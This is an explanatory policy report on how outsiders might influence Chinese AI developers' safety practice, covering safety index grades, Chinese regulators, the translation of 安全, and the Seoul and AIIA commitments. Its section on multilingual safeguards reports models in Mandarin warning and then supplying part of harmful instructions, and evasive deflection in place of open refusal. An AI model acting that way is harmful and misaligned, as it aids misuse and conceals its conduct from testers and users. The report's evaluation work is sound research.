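# Indirect channels for influencing Chinese AI developers' safety practice

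## Chinese AI developers, their safety practice and the routes that reach them

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models and give many of them away as open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, without going through the developer's own app or paid interface. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, so the downloaded copies reflect whatever it did or failed to do about risk before release.

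Severe risks here means large-scale harm from misuse of a model (in cyberattacks, or in making biological or chemical weapons) or from people losing control over an AI system. Safety advocates in America and Europe have few direct means of changing how a company in Beijing or Hangzhou handles these risks, which leaves them mainly with indirect channels, the routes by which a safety idea or demand reaches someone who can change what a developer does. These channels include voluntary commitments, Chinese regulators and standards committees, safety institutes, go-betweens such as the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, model testing inside China, the rules of foreign markets, and official and unofficial talks. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, and unofficial talks between scientists or other experts Track 2.

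### The developers

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls it. He held nearly 90 per cent of the company before it first took outside money in 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most investors in that round had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no votes and locked up their money for five years. Only the state's AI investment fund bought in directly and kept its voting rights, as The Decoder reported in *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Powerful state-backed institutions joined a later round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and Chinese public bodies are among its main users. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March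 2025 count of at least 72 local government agencies that had built its models into their systems.

Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, was spun off from Tsinghua University, has funding from Alibaba, Tencent and state entities, and listed in Hong Kong in 2026. It releases its GLM models with open weights. It has no large cloud business, so it serves clients on other companies' computers. Some of its users are American. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has steered employees towards cheaper models, including GLM, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*.

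Alibaba is a listed technology group whose cloud subsidiary develops Qwen. The models bring in customers for its cloud, and Alibaba names HP and AstraZeneca among its clients. Most Qwen releases have open weights, but Alibaba keeps some models closed. Heads of Chinese labs told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues that keeping models closed is a business decision. Their report, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), draws on conversations around Shanghai's annual AI conference.

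Moonshot AI, a private Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile. It had to move its legal home from offshore to mainland China to win regulators' approval for a Hong Kong listing, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. Anyone may download its Kimi K3, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it too expensive for most customers to run. Moonshot is therefore in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting the model for a share of revenue, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*.

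ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, and Tencent, the listed owner of WeChat, are mainly consumer internet companies, and both have released open-weight and closed models. Tencent also holds stakes in three competitors, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. MiniMax, a start-up that sells consumer apps and releases open-weight models, listed in Hong Kong in 2026.

### What safety practice consists of

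A developer's safety practice is what it does about risk, and outsiders can observe six parts of it.

The most formal safety practice is a safety framework, a published policy that sets out risk thresholds and what the developer will do when a model nears them. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had none by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades and compares AI companies.

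Dangerous-capability tests measure, before release, whether a model could help someone do things such as produce a pathogen or break into a network. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test what Claude Opus 4.7 could contribute to known weapons. Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding vulnerabilities in real software, but presents it as a measure of skill and draws no conclusion about risk. Researchers at the Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological, chemical or cyber risk testing for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

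Safeguards stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for abuse. A developer can run filters and monitoring only on its own service. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without either and retrain it to stop refusing. The release decision (whether to release, when, to whom, and with or without the weights) therefore matters much more, and it can't be reversed once the weights are public.

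Staffing is harder to see from outside. Alibaba has one safety team working on the Qwen models and another in the group's security department. The index's reviewers gave both Alibaba and Z.ai a little credit for having dedicated teams. Disclosure varies more than the companies' common reputation for silence suggests. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek followed its R1 model with a peer-reviewed paper that included a 12-page safety report, and that Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 had a separate section on safety evaluations. The reports on Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 concentrated on benchmark performance.

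### The baseline in mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since 2024. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents, and e-mailed each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the Beijing-based researcher Yi Zeng, then graded the companies in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domains into an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. This edition did not cover Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent or MiniMax.

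| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | D |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic came first, with a C+. xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French) failed overall. Z.ai and Alibaba, also Chinese, finished above xAI and Mistral, so a company's nationality does not determine its grade. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review of those tests. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, Z.ai fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-.

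The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell whether a company has bad safety practices or is just not disclosing what it does, because companies control what they disclose. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey; Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Chinese rules also direct documentation to regulators, through filings and security assessments, whereas an American company might publish a policy on its website. The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain, but the summary does not show what a company's own filing contains.

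Z.ai and Alibaba got their best marks in the current-harms domain, where outsiders can run safety benchmarks on the models without waiting for the developer to publish anything. Each got a C-, ahead of Meta's D-. This fits the idea that they lose marks in a disclosure-based index because they publish little. It does not show that they test for severe risks in private, since those benchmarks mostly measure how a model handles ordinary harmful requests.

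Other evidence makes a large hidden safety programme unlikely. Graylin and colleagues left a July 2026 event in Shanghai with the impression that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control barely figures in their priorities. This impression comes from unnamed contacts at one event, but it does not depend on what the companies publish. The index is probably right about the broad picture for the three Chinese companies but unreliable on fine differences, such as the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. Its evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before Z.ai delayed its GLM-5.3 model.

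### Why Western criticism has little hold

The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to create reputational pressure. A bad grade hurts a company only if the people it depends on hear about it and care, and most of the people a Chinese developer depends on don't read the index.

Customers are one possible route to Chinese developers, but a local government running DeepSeek on its own servers has no reason to consult an American nonprofit's scorecard. Foreign buyers are a more promising audience, and Graylin and colleagues report that a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from abroad. So far, though, price seems to be a large part of the appeal for these buyers.

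The regulators are different too. Chinese authorities must approve a chatbot before a developer can offer it to the Chinese public, and they concentrate on information security and political content. Press coverage does little to make up for these differences. The outlets that the Future of Life Institute lists as having covered earlier editions are mostly Western, with Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* among the exceptions, and the Chinese state controls domestic news media.

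Career incentives point the same way. According to Graylin and colleagues, regional leaders, whose favour brings a company office space, computing and political access, are assessed on job creation, business growth, innovation and social stability. These criteria do not include preventing catastrophic misuse of AI. Executives can face personal consequences for displeasing the state. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports of travel restrictions on some at DeepSeek. Researchers at the labs are more exposed to foreign opinion, since open releases are one way they win standing in the international AI community. But that standing comes from good models, and a weak safety section does not obviously reduce it.

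Critics also have a credibility problem. Several Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that if Washington cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because labs short of it test less thoroughly. The argument is self-serving, but the trade-off is real. An American who urges Z.ai to adopt a safety framework also has to explain why Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause, which the index's reviewers complained about.

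Criticism still has some use, and it is weak outside China too. xAI and Mistral failed even though they work within the Western debate. Z.ai returned the 2026 survey, but neither of them did.

### Who answers to whom in China

If Western opinion has little influence on Chinese AI developers, the people with more influence are mostly Chinese officials and the experts around them. Five bodies come up repeatedly.

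| Body | What it does | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Lead AI regulator; writes and enforces rules for public AI services | The central leadership of the state and the Communist Party |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) | Sets industrial policy and shares in enforcement | The State Council, China's cabinet |
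| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | State think tank that also tests models | The industry ministry |
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) | Industry body through which 17 companies signed safety commitments in December 2024 | CAICT runs its secretariat |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Writes most Chinese AI safety standards | The national standards administration, with guidance from the CAC |

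TC260 cannot punish anyone, and companies may in principle ignore its recommended standards. In practice, the CAC and other regulators refer to those standards when judging whether a company has met binding rules, so an idea included in a TC260 text can have legal consequences. CAICT and the AIIA offer advocates better access to companies' engineers and policy staff and can bring much of the industry together, but the AIIA cannot take a product off the market.

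The boundaries between institutions are less clear than a table suggests. Triolo, in Graylin and colleagues, argues that Beijing prefers overlapping institutions to a single independent agency in both AI safety and semiconductors. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its backers present abroad as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, is a network of existing institutions.

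### Four questions for every channel

Channels this different need a common test. Four questions provide one:

1. Does the message reach someone who can decide?
2. Does a reward or a penalty back it?
3. Does it concern severe risks?
4. Can outsiders observe a change?

The people who attend meetings on AI safety cannot always make decisions for their companies. At DeepSeek, Liang decides, and even his investors cannot outvote him. At Alibaba, a release decision may involve the Qwen team, the cloud business and the listed group's management. A safety researcher from any of these companies may agree with everything said at an international workshop but have no say over a launch date.

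Rewards and penalties can come from companies and stock exchanges as well as from the state. A regulator can suspend a service, a cloud company can decline to host a model, and a stock exchange can require a company to describe its risks to investors. Some channels have no penalties and rely on persuasion or professional respect. This makes them weaker, but they can still work when the developer is already partly convinced.

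The question about severe risks is there because a Chinese company can do a lot of work in the name of safety without addressing them. According to contacts of Graylin and colleagues, Chinese authorities' working definition of safety centres on information control. A channel may therefore be very effective at influencing companies but change only how their models answer political questions.

Most claims of influence are hard to verify by observation. A published test result or a postponed release is good evidence that a developer's practice changed, while a signature or a speech is much weaker evidence. Even when practice has clearly changed, outsiders can rarely tell why. A developer might start testing for biological misuse because a regulator hinted at it, a foreign customer asked for it, or its own engineers became alarmed.

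## Language and translation between Chinese and Western safety discussions

Almost every channel has to carry ideas from one language into another, and three kinds of barrier can get in the way. A reading barrier occurs when the intended reader doesn't know the language, and a vocabulary barrier occurs when key words have no close equivalent. An access barrier occurs when the text never reaches the reader because it is on a platform that foreigners don't use, nobody has translated it, or an editor has cut the relevant passage.

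The barriers affect some groups much more than others. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the evidence for managers is thin.

| Group | Reading | Vocabulary | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at Chinese labs | Low; most read English | Low for technical terms | Low |
| Managers at Chinese labs | Probably low; staff can brief them | Moderate; the Chinese word for safety also covers their legal duties | Low |
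| Chinese officials | Moderate; advisers read English for them | High | Low |
| The Chinese public | High | Moderate | Moderate; many rely on edited summaries |
| Western critics | High; few read Chinese | High | High |

### Who reads whom

*Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (The China Project, 2019) summarises an article by Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing about AI. Ding wrote that most Chinese researchers could read English and that nearly all major Western research quickly appeared in Chinese, but that the reverse was not true. His hosts on a McKinsey podcast said that Chinese developers also co-author papers in English, while very few Western practitioners keep up with Chinese work, even when it is openly available. These are impressions from well-placed people, and neither source includes data on readership.

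Citations offer firmer evidence. Ding's newsletter ChinAI, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, covered a 2025 report on AI risks whose four authors came from CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The report cited a German research centre's paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), an international list of software vulnerabilities and Stanford's AI Index. A technician at the AI lab Moonshot once told the analyst Alex Colville that a colleague checks new research papers every morning for ideas to use, as Colville recounts in *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

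The most detailed data concern four American essays on advanced AI, including *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race to superintelligence, and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed the essays. About 85 per cent took no position on the essays' claims, and most of the coverage was serious and sympathetic. *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay probably each had a total readership above one million. Much of the best coverage came from specialist accounts on WeChat, the messaging and publishing app, while the busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

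These figures show exposure, not influence. The study suggests that the commentators may influence policymakers and lab staff, but it did not measure whether anyone at DeepSeek or Alibaba read the essays or acted on them.

There is no comparable count of Westerners who read Chinese. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues compiled the *China x AI Reference List* (2025) as a reading guide for people interested in AI safety. They expect that most of their audience can't read Chinese easily, and warn those readers against forming strong views from the few sources available in English.

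### What gets through

China's internet controls block many foreign services, but all four American essays appear to be freely accessible on the mainland. The summaries Chinese readers see, however, are often edited. Only 43 per cent of the sources in the AI Frontiers study mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". The study attributes these changes mostly to self-censorship by writers and editors, and perhaps also to their readers being more interested in technology than in geopolitics.

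This editing kept the warnings about losing control of AI. If a Western advocate ties a safety demand to rivalry with China, Chinese readers will therefore probably see the demand without the mention of rivalry, and perhaps without the reason for it.

In the other direction, much Chinese material never reaches readers outside China. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted in English. Official documents can also take a long time to be translated. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated one draft safety standard from October 2023 within four weeks. But according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot*, it did not translate a July 2024 government guideline on how China should write its AI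 standards until October 2025, so a critic relying on CSET's translations would have been 15 months behind.

### One word for safety and security

The most troublesome word is 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety and security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and faults and "security" for protection against an attacker. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that in Chinese discussions of AI, 安全 can cover catastrophic risks, the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. When the meaning is unclear from context, he and some other analysts write "safety/security".

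Most translators have to render 安全 as either "safety" or "security", and their choices can mislead. CSET called China's main standard for generative AI services *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Chinese title contains 安全 twice, and CSET translated it once as "security", in "Cybersecurity Technology", and once as "safety". Wagner and colleagues list the same standard as "Basic security requirements". CSET explained in its introduction to a translation of an earlier draft that the standard was mainly about stopping AI from generating content the party finds objectionable, which English readers could easily fail to guess from the title.

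DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), an English version of a Chinese think tank's white paper, uses "security" in a passage about people's long-standing fears of AI. The passage mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Many English speakers would call those fears safety concerns.

The companies' pledges show how much this choice of translation can matter. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, gives the December 2024 AIIA Commitments the English title *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). An expanded version followed in July 2025, with the official English title *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (CnAISDA, 2025). Each Chinese title uses the same word, 安全, once. The English of the first commitment also changed from "safety teams" to "security and safety teams", although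 the 2025 Chinese text has only 安全 there.

The English titles may give readers impressions that the Chinese titles don't support. The 2024 title will probably make them think of the Seoul Commitments and of powerful models going wrong, while the 2025 title may lead them to conclude that Chinese companies have started to put state security first. The later text added a pledge to guard against misuse in high-risk settings and dropped a mention of uncontrollable elements in AI agents, but the titles don't reveal these changes.

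CnAISDA's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name therefore suggests a membership organisation rather than a research network. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggest that the English word order may stress safety for foreign audiences, while the Chinese order keeps development first at home. They add that "association" may have helped to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. When they wrote, the website existed only in English, which fits their view that the body mainly represents China abroad.

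### The China Media Project's criticism

Colville made a broader criticism in 2025, when he worked for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. He argued that the convergence on safety that Western researchers saw was partly imaginary. His main example was the AIIA pledge, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had treated as evidence that Chinese and Western developers agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks.

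Colville compared the pledge with the generative AI standard, which lists 31 main risks and starts with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standard. He concluded that the signatories probably understood 安全 in the party's sense, with political security first. He also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and praised the government's cultural work instead. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

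The criticism is convincing about what companies must do to launch a chatbot in China, but less convincing about what they meant when they signed. Companies that helped draft a standard on political content know the political meaning of 安全 well, but they may also know its other meaning, and a model can have both political filters and protections against misuse.

Context can sometimes clarify what 安全 means. In July 2024 the party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI 安全. Sheehan noted that the phrase appeared in a passage on public security, shortly after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and that the document dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He inferred that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not tell which ones. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) later found that a framework from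 TC260, the standards committee, showed growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open models. These readings are compatible with Colville's because they concern different documents, in which 安全 need not have the same meaning.

### Alignment, loss of control and openness

Technical vocabulary causes less trouble. Chinese researchers translate "alignment", the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match human intentions, as 对齐 (*duiqi*), literally "lining up". CAICT's report lists 价值对齐失效 among the unknown risks of rapidly improving models, and ChinAI translates this as "value alignment lapses". Specialists on both sides can recognise the term, but readers can't learn from a mention in a list of risks what a developer should test.

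The Chinese term for loss of control is 失控 (*shikong*). Chinese policy documents have long used a related word, 可控 (*kekong*, "controllable"), which may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. President Xi Jinping used 失控 in a speech on AI in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She thought it probably referred to AI systems going wrong, but found it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment as Western safety researchers understand it. An advocate may therefore be mistaken to take the use of 失控 as agreement about superintelligence.

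Western newspapers misread the same speech as an endorsement of open-source models. Colville explained in his ASPI newsletter that Xi's phrase, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), is an older slogan that covers sharing research and technology in general. State media had applied it to chip designs a few months earlier. On Colville's reading, Xi left room to keep powerful models closed.

### The translators, human and machine

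Western readers depend on a few projects to follow this debate. Ding, now at George Washington University, has written the ChinAI newsletter for years and had reached issue 361 by June 2026. Readers vote on what he translates, and his budget is modest. For the CAICT report, he worked from a slide version and invited volunteers to help with the full text. DigiChina, at Stanford University, publishes translations and asks specialists to interpret major announcements. CSET translates standards and policies, often through a professional firm. AGORA collects policy documents, labels its copies unofficial and marks summaries that a second editor has not yet checked.

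Concordia AI publishes an English newsletter, AI Safety in China, which compares the wording of official statements over time. After the party's Politburo discussed AI in April 2025, the newsletter reported that the government had used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI for the first time, which a reader could not have learned from a translation of that statement alone.

Few people do this work, so other writers reuse their translations, and mistakes can spread this way. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, cites DigiChina's translation of China's 2017 AI plan. AGORA's copy of the AIIA Commitments lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd." DeepSeek's Chinese name, 深度求索, combines "deep" with a word for seeking,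 so "DeepQuest" is a reasonable literal translation, but it doesn't tell English readers which company it is. The page also lists 01.AI as "Zero One Everything", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu" and ByteDance's cloud business as "Volcano Engine". A critic who searched the page for DeepSeek, MiniMax or ByteDance would find none of them and might accuse all three of refusing to sign.

Machine translation now lets anyone get the gist of a Chinese policy document in seconds, but details are harder. A Chinese translator showed this in an essay that Ding covered in ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* in 2024. She gave Google Translate and ChatGPT an English sentence reporting "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak more slowly. Both translated the phrase to mean that there was evidence, with some limits, when it meant that the evidence was too weak to support the conclusion.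 Reports on AI risk often use this kind of wording. Newer systems may well translate that sentence correctly, but they cannot recover a distinction between safety and security that the Chinese writer never made, or help a reader who doesn't know that a document exists.

### Safeguards in two languages

Language also affects how models behave, so a safety test in English may not predict how a model responds in Chinese, and vice versa.

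The clearest evidence concerns politics. Pan and Xu (2026), as cited in *PowerBench* (2026), found that Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, examined ten models from several countries and found that, in Chinese, the Chinese-developed models shifted from open refusal towards deflection. They avoided the request without plainly declining it, so a tester who counts only refusals would miss this shift.

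*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how DeepSeek and four Western models rated the acceptability of people's conduct in short scenarios. DeepSeek's ratings differed most from the others when the scenarios were in Mandarin and involved institutional themes such as corruption. The difference was modest, and the analysis was exploratory.

The gap looks smaller outside politics. *PowerBench* tested 22 models with requests that could shift power between people or groups. None of the requests were about Chinese politics, and the models refused them in Chinese about as often as they did on average across eight languages.

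Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom and elsewhere tested safeguards more directly, using prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages, including Mandarin, than in English. In Mandarin, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. The two models tested were French and American, so the result shows that language can matter, but not how much it matters for Qwen or GLM.

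The exercise also showed that literal translations left foreign names and legal assumptions in the prompts. The AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin answers, often because it treated a warning as sufficient. A foreign tester who translates an English benchmark and uses another model to grade the answers could therefore make a Chinese product look safer than it is.

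Test results can also depend on how the tester accesses the model. Liu and colleagues point out that a downloaded copy lacks the filters on the developer's own service but keeps any restrictions trained into the weights. If a tester compares downloaded weights in English with the developer's app in Chinese, both the language and the means of access differ, and the tester cannot tell from the results which one caused a difference.

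### Language or incentives?

Zhipu's record suggests that language is not the main obstacle to better safety practice. If it were, Chinese companies that understood the Western arguments should behave much like Western companies that take them seriously. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement on red lines for AI with Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. The company signed the Seoul Commitments two months later, but two years after that it still had no safety framework.

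Sheehan found in 2024 that university groups were producing much of China's technical work on frontier safety, often building on Western research, while leading companies published relatively little. Researchers at universities and companies can read the same English papers, but they face different incentives, since a professor benefits from publishing a good safety paper while a company has to ship its next model.

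Safety requirements can be hard to enforce even when they need no translation. CSET's introduction to the final Chinese generative AI standard questioned whether its stricter measures were enforceable, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the industry.

A more plausible version of the language argument concerns people rather than words. An older forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, attributed the field's slow growth to a shortage of people who could work in both Western effective altruist circles and Chinese technical ones. Such people can explain why a safety idea matters in terms that a Chinese engineer or official finds persuasive, which a translation alone cannot do. But they still have to persuade managers who are short of computing power and racing competitors.

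Language therefore explains less of the developers' behavior than incentives do, but more of their Western critics' mistakes. Better translation would help critics see what a company has already promised, which regulator it answers to, and whether a new rule concerns bioweapons or political speech, but it would do much less to persuade a company to delay a launch.

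## Voluntary commitments made in Seoul and in the Chinese industry alliance

Chinese developers have signed two sets of safety commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments at a summit in May 2024, and the AIIA, a Chinese industry body, organised its own seven months later. These commitments are an attractive starting point for foreign critics because it is easier to ask a company to keep its word than to adopt someone else's rules. But the two texts contain different promises, and a critic who confuses them may accuse a company of breaking a promise it never made.

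### How a voluntary commitment works in theory

A voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty of its own, so the pressure to keep it has to come from other people's opinions of the company. The company makes a public promise specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach. A convenor, usually a government or an industry body, gathers the signatures and later asks each company what it has done. The companies disclose their answers, and customers, investors, officials and journalists compare them. A company that has done nothing looks bad to people whose good opinion it needs, so managers who expect this do the work beforehand.

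Any of these steps can fail. If a promise is vague, nobody can show that a company broke it. A convenor may lose interest after the summit, or may not want to embarrass its own members. The company may not depend on the people who read its disclosures.

Signing can also benefit a company before it has followed through. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gave DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral a little credit for signing commitments, although none had a safety framework. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic, and DeepSeek and Mistral still received an F.

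### What the Seoul signatories owe

Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The framework must set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and word them so that someone could check whether a model has crossed them. It must also describe its mitigations, the measures that will keep the risk below the threshold, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting unreleased weights from theft.

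The text lets each company set its own numerical thresholds, and these vary widely. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's framework covers events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also names levels of model capability that could lead to such harm and require stronger safeguards.

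Under the most demanding commitment, a signatory may continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the risk left after mitigation will stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the signatory commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This promise is especially hard to keep for a company that releases open weights, although the text doesn't discuss such releases. Since users can strip out many safeguards, the developer would have to show that the model stays below the threshold without them, or withhold the weights. Zhipu, which releases the weights of its GLM models, has faced this problem since it signed.

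Signatories also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They promised to use internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm, and to give safety work enough staff and money. They said they would explain what part governments, researchers and the public play in their assessments.

The text gives companies some discretion. They may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, and share it with their home government instead. They may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they explain the change publicly. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the leaders could argue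 that its models don't count. That argument would be awkward for a developer that markets its models as rivals to the world's best, and the text doesn't exempt any signatory from publishing a framework.

The greater weakness is that the text makes no one responsible for checking compliance. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the Future of Life Institute have done some of this checking, but the companies made no promise to either of them.

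### The three Chinese signatories

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories to the Seoul commitments. At the time, it had the third-largest share of the Chinese market for language models sold to businesses. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and warns against taking their absence as a lack of interest. He doesn't establish why the others did not sign.

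Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign at the Paris summit, and two did just before it. On 7 February 2025, the British government added MiniMax and 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, along with two American companies, Nvidia and Magic, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). That brought the number of signatories to 20. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before their frameworks were due, so they had either prepared well or signed without expecting to meet the deadline.

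The three Chinese signatories did not meet the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a version from the first half of 2025, lists the published frameworks of 11 signatories. IBM and Samsung had published something related that fell short of a framework for severe risks across their models. The remaining seven, which had published nothing, were the three Chinese signatories, Mistral, Nvidia, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

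All three Chinese signatories failed to publish, compared with four of the 17 others. Three companies are too few to support a general claim about Chinese developers, particularly as two had only just signed. But later in 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had yet fulfilled the commitments and called compliance elsewhere patchy.

### What Zhipu has published

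The evidence on Zhipu (Z.ai) briefly conflicted in late 2025. In a table on the Seoul Commitments, the Future of Life Institute recorded the company's framework as published, with implementation in progress. But in a separate review of safety frameworks for the same edition of the index, the institute could find no public framework from the company.

The first entry most likely came from the company itself. Its wording nearly matches a multiple-choice answer in the institute's survey of companies, and other details in that edition, such as the size of Z.ai's safety staff, appear to come from the company's replies. The second entry records what researchers found when they looked for a document.

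In the 2026 survey for the next edition, Z.ai (Zhipu) chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", and the Future of Life Institute changed the table to match. If the company had published a framework in 2025, it would have had no reason to deny it a few months later. Zhipu was therefore at least 15 months late in June 2026, and it is not known to have published its own framework since. Its later decision to delay GLM-5.3 is not a substitute, because a framework would tell outsiders in advance what would make the company delay a model.

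Zhipu's other survey answers suggest that it has some internal rules. It reported a formal written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if testing showed that a model had exceeded the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI, whose overall score was more than twice Zhipu's, told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. But Zhipu has never published its threshold, so outsiders can't tell what would trigger a notification, or whether the threshold covers biological weapons as well as, say, banned political content.

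Zhipu also told the institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable, but had not published it because the field was developing quickly and the solutions remained uncertain. Companies can already address this difficulty under the Seoul text by publishing a framework and revising it later.

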